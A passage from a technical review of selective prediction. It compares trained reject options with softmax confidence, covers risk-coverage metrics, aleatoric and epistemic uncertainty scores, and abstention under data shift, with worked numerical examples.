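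The method had no benefit when the walking robot received a single shove at the start, because the later situations resembled those in training and the policies rarely disagreed. When the shift is large, the system may instead stop in nearly every episode, since the bound on stopping in the new environment, as with Rejectron, increases with its distance from the training environment. The guarantee for a system that hands over control also assumes that the expert can take over at any moment without penalty, which is a hard condition to meet for a car in traffic or a robot that asks a person for help.

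## Benchmarks of softmax confidence and trained reject options

An error-rate guarantee holds for any score, but a score that ranks errors last lets the system answer more inputs at the same error rate. The simplest score is softmax response, which thresholds the confidence of an ordinary network trained to answer every input. Since 2019, several research groups have instead trained networks to reject inputs, expecting them to decide better when to abstain.

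### How networks learn to abstain

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare the idea to an exam with ten questions, of which students answer only five. A student who studies the five easiest topics should beat one who studies all ten. Their network has a shared body and three outputs, called heads. The prediction head gives the label, and the selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether to answer. The training loss for these two heads is

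selective risk + λ × max(0, target coverage − actual coverage)²

Each training example counts towards the selective risk in proportion to its selection output. Without the second term, the network could reduce its risk by rejecting almost everything. With λ = 32, as in the experiments, a coverage of 70% against a target of 80% adds a penalty of 0.32. The third head learns to label every training image and accounts for half of the total loss. It keeps the network from concentrating on a subset of the images before it has learned useful features. This head is not used after training.

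SelectiveNet trains a separate network for each target coverage, but a user can also change the coverage of an existing network by moving its threshold. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 90% coverage had an error rate of 0.79% at 80% coverage, slightly lower than the 0.86% of the network trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, its error rate was 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%.

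Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, avoid the separate networks by treating classification as a horse race. The network divides a stake of 1 among the labels and a reserve, which is an extra output class. The stake on the true label pays o times its value, the other stakes are lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. Training maximizes the average logarithm of

o × (stake on the true label) + reserve

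The payoff o must lie between 1 and the number of labels. Below 1, betting never makes a profit, and above the number of labels, spreading the stake evenly always does, so keeping a reserve has no benefit. After training, the system abstains on the inputs for which it keeps the largest reserve. Training can fail when the payoff is low. On CIFAR-10, networks with o below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything unless they first trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the ordinary loss.

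*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds an extra class, but uses the network's earlier predictions to set the targets. It keeps a running average of the probability the network assigns to each training example's label. If that average is 0.9, the loss puts a weight of 0.9 on the label and 0.1 on abstaining. If it is 0.3, as may happen with a mislabelled image, abstaining gets a weight of 0.7. Rabanser notes that this weighting starts only after a period of ordinary training, so that the network first learns to classify.

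Applying softmax response to an ensemble's averaged probabilities improves the confidence score without training the networks to reject inputs. Albzour and Lam explain that averaging suppresses confident errors made by only one member. For example, if one of five networks gives a wrong label a probability of 0.98 and the other four give it 0.30, the average is about 0.44.

A related method, described in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), trains one network instead of several and saves copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. For a new input, it compares the checkpoints' predictions with the final network's and abstains if they disagree too much, giving more weight to disagreements later in training. Each input still has to pass through many checkpoints.

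### Better rejection or a better classifier?

The early papers reported clear gains over softmax response. These are the error rates on CIFAR-10, all with the same type of network:

| Method | 100% coverage | 95% coverage | 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 6.79% | 4.55% | 2.89% |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 4.16% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 3.49% | 2.19% |
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 3.37% | 1.93% |

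Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training were more accurate than the ordinary network before rejecting any images. Per 100 images, the ordinary network made 6.79 errors, and the ten images that softmax response rejected contained 4.19 of them. The ten that Deep Gamblers rejected contained 4.15 of its 6.12 errors. The two methods removed almost the same number of errors, so Deep Gamblers had fewer left because it made fewer initially. But it also removed a somewhat larger share of its own errors (68% against 62%), so the comparison doesn't settle which score ranks the images better.

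The SelectiveNet row is also inconclusive, because Geifman and El-Yaniv trained the method only for coverage targets of 95% and below, and list the same error for every method at full coverage. Some of the differences at low coverage also come from very few images. In a test on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs, the error rates at 80% coverage were 0.35% for SelectiveNet, 0.46% for Deep Gamblers and 0.68% for softmax response, or about 14, 18 and 27 errors.

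In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and colleagues took networks trained with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training, ignored the trained rejection scores, and applied softmax response to the ordinary class outputs instead. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this selected inputs better than the trained scores did. They conclude that the methods' advantage came from training a classifier that generalizes better, rather than from the selection mechanism. CIFAR-10 was a partial exception, where Deep Gamblers' own score was usually slightly better.

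Liu and colleagues had already suggested something similar. They point out that the best reserve can be calculated from the label probabilities without training a network, and they consider the improved internal features the core of their method.

That calculation also reveals a weakness in the reserve as a rejection score. With three labels and a payoff of 2.5, the best bets for two inputs are:

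| True label probabilities | Chance of error | Best stakes | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.67 |

For the first input, a gambler can bet half on each of the two possible labels and get back 1.25 whichever is right, so no reserve is needed. But a classifier has to name one label and will be wrong half the time. Ranking by the reserve therefore means answering the riskier input first, while softmax response with the same probabilities would rank the two correctly. A real network only approximates these ideal bets, so this may not be the main reason for the results on ImageNet100. Even so, perfect training would not necessarily fix the score.

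Given Feng and colleagues' result, a developer can still use one of these methods to train a better classifier, then have it abstain based on its softmax confidence.

### When the softmax score is the problem

Softmax response works better for some networks than for others. Galil and colleagues applied it to 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that one vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, could answer 47% of the images with 99% accuracy, or 80% with 95% accuracy. EfficientNet-V2-XL, another strong classifier, could not reach either accuracy at any coverage. Networks trained to imitate another network's outputs (distillation) tended to have better confidence scores than other networks.

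EfficientNet-V2-XL's apparent weakness at selective prediction comes from its softmax score. A simple fix is to divide the raw scores for each image by their p-norm and use the highest rescaled score as the confidence. The p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the scores' absolute values, each raised to the power p, and the developer chooses p on held-out labelled data. The fix eliminates the weakness without changing any of the network's predicted labels.

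If a trained reject option beats softmax response on a network like this one, it may be only because softmax response needed a simple correction.

### What the measures reward

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, depends on both the classifier's accuracy and its ranking of errors. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two. For a large test set with error rate e, a random ranking gives an AURC of e, and a perfect ranking gives e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e). Excess AURC subtracts the perfect value from the classifier's AURC. Normalized AURC then divides the result by the difference between the random and perfect values, so it is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

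AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, doesn't depend on the error rate. Rabanser and Papernot report that Galil and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed another area, AUGRC. It replaces selective risk with the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer. At a single threshold, a system could lower this share just by answering less often. The area removes that advantage because it averages over every coverage, so all systems answer equally often. For a large test set,

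AUGRC = e × (1 − e) × (1 − AUROC) + e² ÷ 2

To see why, suppose the threshold is the confidence of one randomly chosen input. A second random input receives a wrong answer if the classifier misclassifies it, which has probability e, and its confidence is above the threshold. When the second input is misclassified, its confidence is above the threshold with probability 1 − AUROC if the first input was classified correctly, and with probability one half if the first was also misclassified.

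Here are the five measures for three imaginary classifiers. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the others.

| Classifier | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate, random order | 0.050 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 70% accurate, perfect order | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 70% accurate, random order | 0.300 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.150 |

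The first two classifiers have the same AURC, although the first has useless confidence scores and the second has ideal ones. Excess AURC separates them, but it is five times as high for the third classifier as for the first, even though both rank predictions at random. Normalized AURC and AUROC are the same for the first and third classifiers. That is appropriate for a researcher comparing confidence scores, but not for a user choosing a system, who also benefits from accuracy. AUGRC takes accuracy into account and is better for the first classifier than for the second.

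The measures can give conflicting results even when two scores rank the same predictions. Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets two wrong. Score X ranks one error first and the other last, while score Y ranks them fourth and fifth.

| Score | AURC | AUGRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.303 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.194 | 0.13 | 0.375 |

Y is better by AURC, and X is better by the other two metrics. AURC penalizes the error at the top of X's list heavily because that error is a large share of the answers at low coverage. Moving an error up one place always adds the same amount to AUGRC. Y is still better after AURC is corrected for accuracy, since both scores belong to the same classifier.

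Which score is better depends on the reject cost. At a reject cost of 0.05, the best threshold for Y accepts three images, all classified correctly, and gives an average loss of 0.035, while the best threshold for X rejects every image and gives a loss of 0.05. At a reject cost of 0.4, the best threshold for X accepts nine images with one error and gives a loss of 0.14, while the best threshold for Y accepts every image and gives a loss of 0.20.

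### Standings in 2026

In the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with 23 alternatives, averaging over three runs. They measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, where higher is better. A selection of the results:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.935 |
| Ensemble-style credal method (CreEns) | 0.931 |
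| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 |
| Ordinary network | 0.927 |
| Dropout | 0.921 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 |
| Posterior network, also evidential | 0.879 |

Credal methods represent uncertainty by a set of label distributions. Dropout switches off random parts of the network and averages over many such runs. Only six of the 23 alternatives scored higher than the ordinary network, and two tied with it. The ensemble's average error over all rejection rates was about 11% lower than the ordinary network's (0.065 against 0.073), but this modest gain required several times the computation. CIFAR-10 left even less room for improvement, with areas of 0.997 and 0.993.

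The benchmark's area metric doesn't correct for accuracy, so part of the ensemble's lead may come from more accurate predictions. The comparison also leaves out SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training. It therefore supports softmax-style confidence over other ways of estimating uncertainty, but adds no evidence to Feng and colleagues' comparison with trained rejection scores. Work on such training continues, for example in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026).

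Other researchers try to improve the confidence score of a trained network. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) compared softmax response with 19 other scores, averaging over 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images. All the scores ranked the same predictions, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. Their own method, CANARY, supplements softmax confidence with a measure of how far an image's internal features lie from those of training images in the predicted class, after removing the directions in which the features vary most. These directions mainly separate the classes, and the softmax already reflects that information.

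| Network | Softmax response, excess AURC | CANARY, excess AURC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0582 | 0.0578 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0614 | 0.0569 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.0875 | 0.0780 |

On ViT-B/16, none of the other 18 scores beat softmax response. The gain from CANARY was larger where softmax response was weaker. Its weight on softmax confidence ranged from 0.95 on the networks with strong softmax scores to 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4. This suggests that features can provide useful information about errors, but mostly as a supplement to softmax confidence.

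The lower places in this ranking depend on the measure used. TrustScore checks whether an image's neighbours among the training features belong to the predicted class, while fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. On EfficientNet-B4, TrustScore had a better excess AURC than fDBD (0.0896 against 0.0951), but fDBD had a slightly better AUGRC (0.1596 against 0.1606) and a higher AUROC.

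Accuracy doesn't reliably predict selective performance either. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) tested networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. Some of the most accurate networks on attacked images had comparatively poor AUGRC on those images.

### From a ranking to a threshold

A hospital that must decide 95% of cases automatically gains nothing from excellent ranking among the most confident 30%. It should compare the candidate systems' error rates at 95% coverage rather than their areas under the risk-coverage curve, using enough test cases to distinguish a real difference from chance.

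A benchmark ranking also doesn't provide the threshold for a given reject cost, because all these areas depend only on the order of the inputs. A developer still needs labelled data from the intended use to relate the score to the actual chance of error.

Reaching a required coverage takes data that the network was not trained on. Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75% coverage on CIFAR-10. Softmax response, with a threshold set on the training images, answered only 64% of the test images. SelectiveNet, which had the target in its training loss and answered whenever its selection output exceeded 0.5, answered 80%. Training images are a poor guide to coverage because the network has already learned from them. A sample that the network has not seen can correct this. The sample needs no labels, since coverage depends only on how many inputs pass the threshold, but checking the error rate among those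 inputs does require them.

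## Experiments comparing total, aleatoric and epistemic scores

A model that returns a second-order distribution can reject inputs based on their total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In theory, if the learner's beliefs are accurate, total uncertainty gives the lowest average loss and epistemic uncertainty gives the lowest regret. Experiments can test whether this also holds for real models, whose beliefs are imperfect. If all three scores come from the same model, the comparison isn't affected by differences in accuracy between models.

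With one label per test input, researchers can measure average loss but usually not regret. In a simulation, they know the label probabilities exactly and can measure both. When many people have labelled each input, researchers can estimate regret, because the share of people who chose a label approximates its probability.

### One label per input

Hofman and colleagues compared the scores using random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the training examples into groups by their features and, for a new input, returns the class shares in that input's group. The trees play the same role as the networks in an ensemble. The task in the CoverType dataset is to predict the type of forest on a piece of land from map data, and the task in Poker Hand is to name a poker hand from its five cards. The researchers trained forests of 20 trees on 70% of the data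 and tested them on 10,000 of the remaining examples, repeating this three times.

They calculated total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty under log, Brier and zero-one loss, then used each of the nine scores to reject inputs. The table gives the error rate averaged over all coverages for some of the scores, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Score used to reject | CoverType | Poker Hand |
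|---|---|---|
| Total, zero-one | 0.204 ± 0.004 | 0.156 ± 0.015 |
| Total, Brier | 0.217 ± 0.003 | 0.159 ± 0.015 |
| Total, log (entropy) | 0.234 ± 0.003 | 0.171 ± 0.015 |
| Aleatoric, zero-one | 0.225 ± 0.007 | 0.236 ± 0.009 |
| Aleatoric, log | 0.243 ± 0.008 | 0.233 ± 0.009 |
| Epistemic, zero-one | 0.233 ± 0.001 | 0.193 ± 0.022 |
| Epistemic, log | 0.276 ± 0.011 | 0.224 ± 0.027 |

Total uncertainty under zero-one loss had the lowest area on both datasets, as the theory predicts. On Poker Hand, its average error rate was about a third lower than that of the aleatoric score and a fifth lower than that of the epistemic score.

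On CoverType, using the wrong loss did as much harm as using the wrong component. Entropy, which is total uncertainty under log loss, had an area of 0.234, worse than the zero-one aleatoric score (0.225) and no better than the zero-one epistemic score (0.233). If a study compares entropy with an epistemic score built from another loss, the difference may come from the loss as well as the component.

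The aleatoric score beat the epistemic one on CoverType, but the epistemic score did better on Poker Hand. Tree depth is a likely reason. On CoverType, each tree could make at most 5 successive splits, which gives at most 32 groups, so most groups contain many examples from several classes. On Poker Hand the limit was 20, enough for about a million groups. A group with only one or two examples often puts all its probability on one class. If every tree did this for every input, the aleatoric estimate would always be zero and the epistemic estimate would equal the total.

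Poker Hand also provides a test of regret, even with one label per input. The five cards fully determine the name of the hand, so the best possible predictor makes no errors, and every error the forest makes counts as regret. The true aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and perfect estimates of total and epistemic uncertainty would be identical. The forest's estimates differed because its aleatoric score included some epistemic uncertainty. The total score still included that part, which may explain why it ranked the errors better than the epistemic score did.

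The researchers also measured performance by log loss and Brier loss. In all six combinations of dataset and performance measure, the total score with the matching loss had a lower area than every aleatoric or epistemic score. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Under log loss on CoverType, for example, the areas (± standard deviation) were 0.916 ± 0.021 for total and 0.938 ± 0.030 for aleatoric uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty was clearly worse at 1.047 ± 0.011. Each run used a new forest and new test examples, which could raise or lower all the areas together, so the differences between scores may vary less between runs than the areas themselves.

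The evidence for matching the loss exactly is weaker. The matching total score was the best of the three total scores in only three of the six combinations. In the other three, a total score with a different loss was ahead by a negligible 0.001 or 0.002. The matching score had a clear advantage only for zero-one loss on CoverType.

Even that advantage may not show up on image benchmarks. In an earlier version of the study, Hofman and colleagues found that the two most probable classes together held 98.9% of the probability on an average CIFAR-10 test image. The three total scores rank inputs the same way when only two labels have any probability, so their curves were almost the same. The earlier version also tested a fourth loss, the spherical loss, whose total uncertainty is 1 − √(Σ p̄(y)²). This always ranks inputs in the same order as the Brier version, 1 − Σ p̄(y)², so the two are equivalent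 for rejection.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi et al., 2024) compared nineteen methods and found that, on standard benchmarks, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of the same model had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates capture the same kind of uncertainty. But the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties might also be correlated, and datasets with one label per image can't show whether they are.

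### Simulated data

Franc and Paplham tested their epistemic rule on simulated regression problems. For each trial, they drew a random cubic polynomial as the true function, then a training set of noisy points from it. They gave the learner the distribution of the polynomials and the noise level at each input, so it could calculate its posterior exactly. They measured the area under the curve of regret against coverage for training sets of different sizes, averaged over 3,000 trials.

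The epistemic score gave the lowest regret at every training set size. The total score did almost as well with few training points, but it fell behind as the training set grew, and its results approached those of the aleatoric score.

Two inputs from the simulation show why. Before training, the learner's uncertainty about the polynomial gives its prediction at x an epistemic variance of 1 + 0.1(x² + x⁴ + x⁶). The noise variance is 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², as in the earlier straight-line example. For simplicity, suppose the training data reduce the epistemic variance at both inputs to 1% of its starting value.

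| | x = −2 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1.54 | 3.34 |
| Epistemic variance without data | 9.40 | 1.30 |
| Total variance without data | 10.94 | 4.64 |
| Epistemic variance with data | 0.094 | 0.013 |
| Total variance with data | 1.63 | 3.35 |

Without data, total and epistemic uncertainty both reject x = −2 before x = 1. With data, epistemic uncertainty still rejects x = −2 first, but total uncertainty rejects x = 1 first because of the noise there. Regret is lower at x = 1 than at x = −2, so a user who wants to limit regret should reject x = −2 first.

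The simulation favoured epistemic uncertainty because it measured performance by regret, for which epistemic uncertainty is the optimal score, and because the learner's model of the data was exactly right. The researchers did not report average loss, for which total uncertainty would be optimal under the same conditions. The noise-only rule also used a different predictor, the maximum-likelihood fit instead of the Bayesian one, so its higher regret on small training sets may be partly due to worse predictions.

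Paplhám and colleagues built another simulation to show how much the rejected inputs can differ. Their target function oscillates quickly at one end of the input range and has heavy noise at the other. They fitted one model to 50 training points, then calculated its true risk and regret at every input. The 20% of inputs with the highest risk and the 20% with the highest regret had only about two fifths of their inputs in common. Rejection by risk mostly removed the noisy region, while rejection by regret removed places where the model's curve missed the true one. The example was designed to separate these regions, so it shows that the scores can disagree strongly but not how often they do.

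### Many human labels per input

Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on real images using datasets with several labels per image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The eight datasets of the DCIC collection cover subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL pairs each photograph of a face with several people's guesses of the pictured person's age.

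The researchers tested fourteen ways of estimating uncertainty, including ensembles, dropout and evidential networks. For each method, they used the epistemic estimate to reject inputs and measured how well it ordered the images by true risk and by true regret. They scored each ordering with a normalized area, which is 0 for a perfect order and 1 for a random one. They then ranked the methods by their scores for risk and for regret, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The loss was log loss for the classification datasets and absolute error in years for APPA-REAL.

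The rankings by risk and by regret were similar on most datasets, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10H and 0.92 on APPA-REAL, which suggests that the two tests are not very different. The median correlation for the DCIC datasets was 0.81, excluding Plankton, QualityMRI and Turkey, where the regret ranking changed too much between training runs with different random seeds.

The similarity comes largely from the data and the predictors. The next table shows how much of the true risk was regret and how strongly regret correlated with true risk across the test images. On the DCIC and APPA-REAL datasets, the researchers trained networks either on one label per image or on the share of people who chose each label.

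| Dataset and training labels | Correlation between method rankings | Share of risk that is regret | Correlation of risk and regret across images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, one label | 0.96 | 69% | 0.99 |
| DCIC median, one label | 0.88 | 59% | 0.95 |
| DCIC median, label shares | 0.81 | 37% | 0.76 |
| APPA-REAL, label shares | 0.92 | 35% | 0.69 |
| Pig, label shares | 0.81 | 34% | 0.50 |
| Treeversity#6, one label | 0.98 | 59% | 0.95 |
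| Treeversity#6, label shares | 0.25 | 23% | 0.52 |

A network trained on one label per image learns to give confident answers even when people disagree. Its unavoidable loss and regret are then both high on ambiguous images, so the two rise together. Training on label shares teaches the network to express the ambiguity, which removes much of the regret but leaves the unavoidable loss. On Treeversity#6, one of the DCIC datasets, this change reduced the correlation between the method rankings from 0.98 to 0.25. Random variation in training probably does not explain the drop, because the regret rankings from different seeds still had a correlation of 0.82.

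Paplhám and colleagues give an example in which expected loss and regret rank two images in opposite orders. People split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the first image, and the network predicts the same split, so its expected log loss is 0.69 nats, none of which is regret. Everyone calls the second image a cat, but the network gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its expected log loss is 0.60 nats, all of which is regret. A user who wants a low average loss should reject the ambiguous image first, and one who wants low regret should reject the clear one first.

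The correlation across images doesn't fully predict the agreement between method rankings. It was about the same on Pig (0.50) as on Treeversity#6 (0.52), yet the rankings by risk and by regret had a correlation of 0.81 on Pig. Any single correlation between rankings is uncertain, because there were only fifteen methods and three seeds for each DCIC dataset.

### The three scores on the same networks

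In the rankings above, every method rejects by its epistemic estimate. For CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues also compare each method's total, aleatoric and epistemic estimates on the same predictions. The table gives the normalized areas under zero-one loss for five of the methods, each averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Risk: total | Risk: aleatoric | Risk: epistemic | Regret: total | Regret: aleatoric | Regret: epistemic |
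|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.275 | 0.278 | 0.616 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 0.347 |
| SWAG | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.291 | 0.113 | 0.126 | 0.173 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.981 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.969 |
| Evidential network | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| DDU | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.311 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.089 |

SWAG samples networks with weights similar to those reached late in training. The last-layer Laplace approximation varies only the weights of a trained network's final layer. DDU estimates epistemic uncertainty by measuring how unusual an image's internal features are.

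As expected, total uncertainty ordered the images by risk at least as well as epistemic uncertainty did. More surprisingly, the same was usually true for regret. It held for all fourteen methods under log loss and zero-one loss, and for thirteen under Brier loss. For the ensemble under zero-one loss, even aleatoric uncertainty ordered the images by regret much better than epistemic uncertainty did (0.072 against 0.347).

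This doesn't contradict the theorem that the true epistemic uncertainty gives the best order for regret, because a trained network provides only an estimate of it. An ensemble's zero-one epistemic estimate is zero on every image where all the networks choose the same label, even if that label is wrong. The rule therefore can't separate these shared mistakes from images that all the networks classify correctly, and must choose among them at random. Total uncertainty can still rank them by confidence. The last-layer Laplace approximation appears to be an extreme case. Its epistemic score was almost as bad as a random order, probably because changing only the final layer rarely changed the predicted label.

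The advantage of total uncertainty was smaller under log loss, where epistemic estimates have fewer ties. The ensemble's area for regret was 0.450 with the total estimate and 0.478 with the epistemic one. On this dataset, true risk and true regret ranked the images almost identically under log loss, so a good score for risk must also be a good score for regret. The results therefore show that epistemic estimates can be poor, but not that total uncertainty would be better on data where risk and regret rank examples differently.

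The epistemic score gave the lowest regret in the polynomial simulation, where the learner could calculate its posterior exactly, but usually not on CIFAR-10H, where the posteriors were approximate. A developer who wants to limit regret therefore can't assume that a model's epistemic estimate is the better score just because epistemic uncertainty is the component in the theorem.

### Different measures, different winners

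The loss used to measure performance can also change which method looks best. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's epistemic estimate ranked first of the fourteen for ordering regret under log loss, second under zero-one loss and thirteenth under Brier loss. The correlation between the regret rankings for any two of these losses was only 0.25 to 0.44. The correlation between the risk and regret rankings was 0.96 under log loss but 0.64 under Brier loss.

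The normalized area reflects only how well a method orders inputs, regardless of how large its regret is. Without normalization, the evidential network had the highest regret area under log loss, at 0.814, compared with 0.136 for the ensemble. Its probabilities were so far from people's label shares that even a good order left a lot of regret. The ensemble would be a better choice for someone who wants low regret.

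Researchers often judge epistemic estimates by how well they work for other tasks, such as detecting outliers or active learning (choosing which images to label next). Paplhám and colleagues found that results on these tasks are a poor guide to regret. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between ranking methods by regret and ranking them by outlier detection was 0.18 for outliers similar to the training images and 0.04 for very different ones. The correlation with active learning was also 0.18. On APPA-REAL, the two correlations with outlier detection were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

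The best loss for an epistemic estimate varies with the task too. Hofman and colleagues found that the log-loss version was best for detecting outliers, but the zero-one version needed the fewest labels in active learning on several datasets of small images. They suggest that the zero-one version does well in active learning because it is high only when the plausible predictions disagree about the label, and a new label can resolve that kind of disagreement.

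### The Pareto gap

In theory, a user who wants to limit both risk and regret should threshold a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic components. A model that estimates the two separately could then work for every such user, with the weights adjusted to each. Paplhám and colleagues define the Pareto gap to measure how close real models come to this ideal.

Each rejection rule produces a coverage, a selective risk and an average regret on the answered inputs. The best rules across all weights and thresholds form a surface on which none of these three quantities can improve without another getting worse. The researchers calculate this surface from the human labels. They then try many weights and thresholds on a model's own aleatoric and epistemic estimates and record the results. For each point on the surface, they find the model's closest result, measuring distance only in the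 quantities where the model is worse.

The Pareto gap is the average distance from points on the optimal surface to the model's closest results, divided by the same average for a random order. It is 0 if the model matches the optimal rules and 1 if it does no better than chance. The distance counts only the measures on which the model is worse. For example, suppose that a point on the surface has a coverage of 0.80, with risk and regret at 0.50 and 0.40 of their values at full coverage. The model's closest result has a coverage of 0.75, a relative risk of 0.56 and a relative regret of 0.35. It is worse by 0.05 in coverage and 0.06 in risk, so the distance is √(0.05² + 0.06²), or about 0.078.

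When risk and regret rank the images in the same order, every weighted sum of the two also gives that order, so estimating them separately adds nothing, however accurate the estimates are. Separate estimates were most likely to help on Pig and Treeversity#6, with networks trained on label shares.

| Dataset | Median Pareto gap with both estimates | Median reduction compared with the best single estimate |
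|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.27 | 6% |
| Pig | 0.40 | 4% |
| Treeversity#6 | 0.28 | 9% |
| APPA-REAL | 0.27 | 3% |

The best single estimate could be total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Combining two estimates reduced the gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6, leaving large gaps on both. Even these reductions are optimistic. The researchers chose the weights on the test images and included each single estimate among the options, so the combination could never do worse than the best single estimate and could look slightly better by chance alone. In practice, a developer would have to choose the weights on other data.

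Some methods gained more than the median. On Treeversity#6, the gap fell by 22% for BatchEnsemble, an ensemble that needs less computation because its members share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10H, the largest reduction was 19%, for NatPN, an evidential method. But NatPN's epistemic estimate ranked the images worse than random, and the search allowed negative weights, so part of its gain may come from reversing a bad score. The reductions on QualityMRI were much larger, with a median of 38%, but this is one of the datasets where the regret rankings were unstable.

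The human labels also help to interpret the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found between learned components. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic components had a rank correlation of 0.87 under log loss, so a correlation of 0.8 between a model's estimates may be correct for this dataset. On Pig, the true components had a correlation of −0.16 for networks trained on label shares, so a correlation of 0.8 between the estimates would be a serious error.

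A low correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates isn't evidence that they are good either. On CIFAR-10H, the evidential network's estimates had a correlation of 0.999, yet it had the smallest Pareto gap, 0.06. The ensemble's estimates had a lower correlation, 0.77, but its gap was 0.26. When one order is nearly optimal for every goal, a model can do well even if its two estimates are almost perfectly correlated.

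### How many labels a test of regret needs

Most existing datasets can't show which of the three scores is best for regret. Many have only one label per input, and on most of those with repeated labels, true risk and true regret are too similar to reveal a difference between the scores. Paplhám and colleagues call for new datasets with repeated labels on which true risk and true regret differ.

The number of labels per image also matters, because the shares of people who chose each label are only estimates. Under Brier loss, the regret is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true label probabilities. If n people label an image independently and p(y) is the true probability of label y, chance variation in their labels raises the measured regret on average by

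(1 − Σ p(y)²) ÷ n

This excess is the Brier version of aleatoric uncertainty divided by n. For an image with a true 50/50 split, it is 0.01 with fifty labels and 0.1 with five. It is zero for an image on which everyone agrees. For comparison, the underconfident cat classifier in the earlier example had a Brier regret of 0.245.

With few labels, measured regret is therefore too high on the images with high aleatoric uncertainty. This makes risk and regret look more alike than they are, and could favour total or aleatoric scores in a test meant to measure regret alone. A dataset designed to separate the scores would need most of its labels on the ambiguous images, where the error in measured regret is largest.

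## Tests of abstention on shifted data

Most of the comparisons so far tested models on data similar to their training data. When the data shift, a selective predictor can fail in two ways. In a threshold failure, confidence still ranks the inputs correctly but overstates the chance of being right, so the old threshold accepts too many wrong answers. In a ranking failure, confidence no longer ranks the inputs correctly, so the system rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones.

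Suppose half of all inputs get a confidence of 0.9, half get 0.7, and the reject cost is 0.25. Under Chow's rule, the model then answers the inputs at 0.9 and abstains on the others. The table shows the average loss before and after two possible shifts.

| Situation | Accuracy at confidence 0.9 | Accuracy at confidence 0.7 | Loss with old threshold | Loss with best new threshold | Lowest possible loss |
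|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 90% | 70% | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Threshold failure | 60% | 30% | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ranking failure | 60% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Both shifts initially worsen performance by the same amount. With fresh labels, a developer can fully correct the threshold failure, in this case by making the system abstain on every input. After the ranking failure, no threshold does better than 0.25. With enough fresh labels, the developer could see that the two confidence levels have changed places and swap them. But if easy and hard inputs end up with the same confidence, the system needs a different score.

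### Corrupted photographs and a new hospital

Rabanser and Papernot measured how the gap between a classifier and a perfect ranking changes under shift. They sheared, rotated and moved the points in their simulated data with two interlocking classes. They also used CIFAR-10C, which contains artificially corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, and Camelyon17, a cancer detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images.

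The gap grew as the shifts became stronger, and the classifiers made more confident errors. The simulated data show how this can happen. A classifier is most confident about points far from its decision boundary, so if a shift moves a point far onto the wrong side, the classifier mislabels it with high confidence and doesn't abstain.

However, a growing gap doesn't prove that the ranking got worse. Its area, the excess AURC, increases with the error rate even when the order stays random. Corruption also makes some images ambiguous, and the gap includes the resulting unavoidable errors. A study has to correct for the drop in accuracy to detect a ranking failure.

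### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

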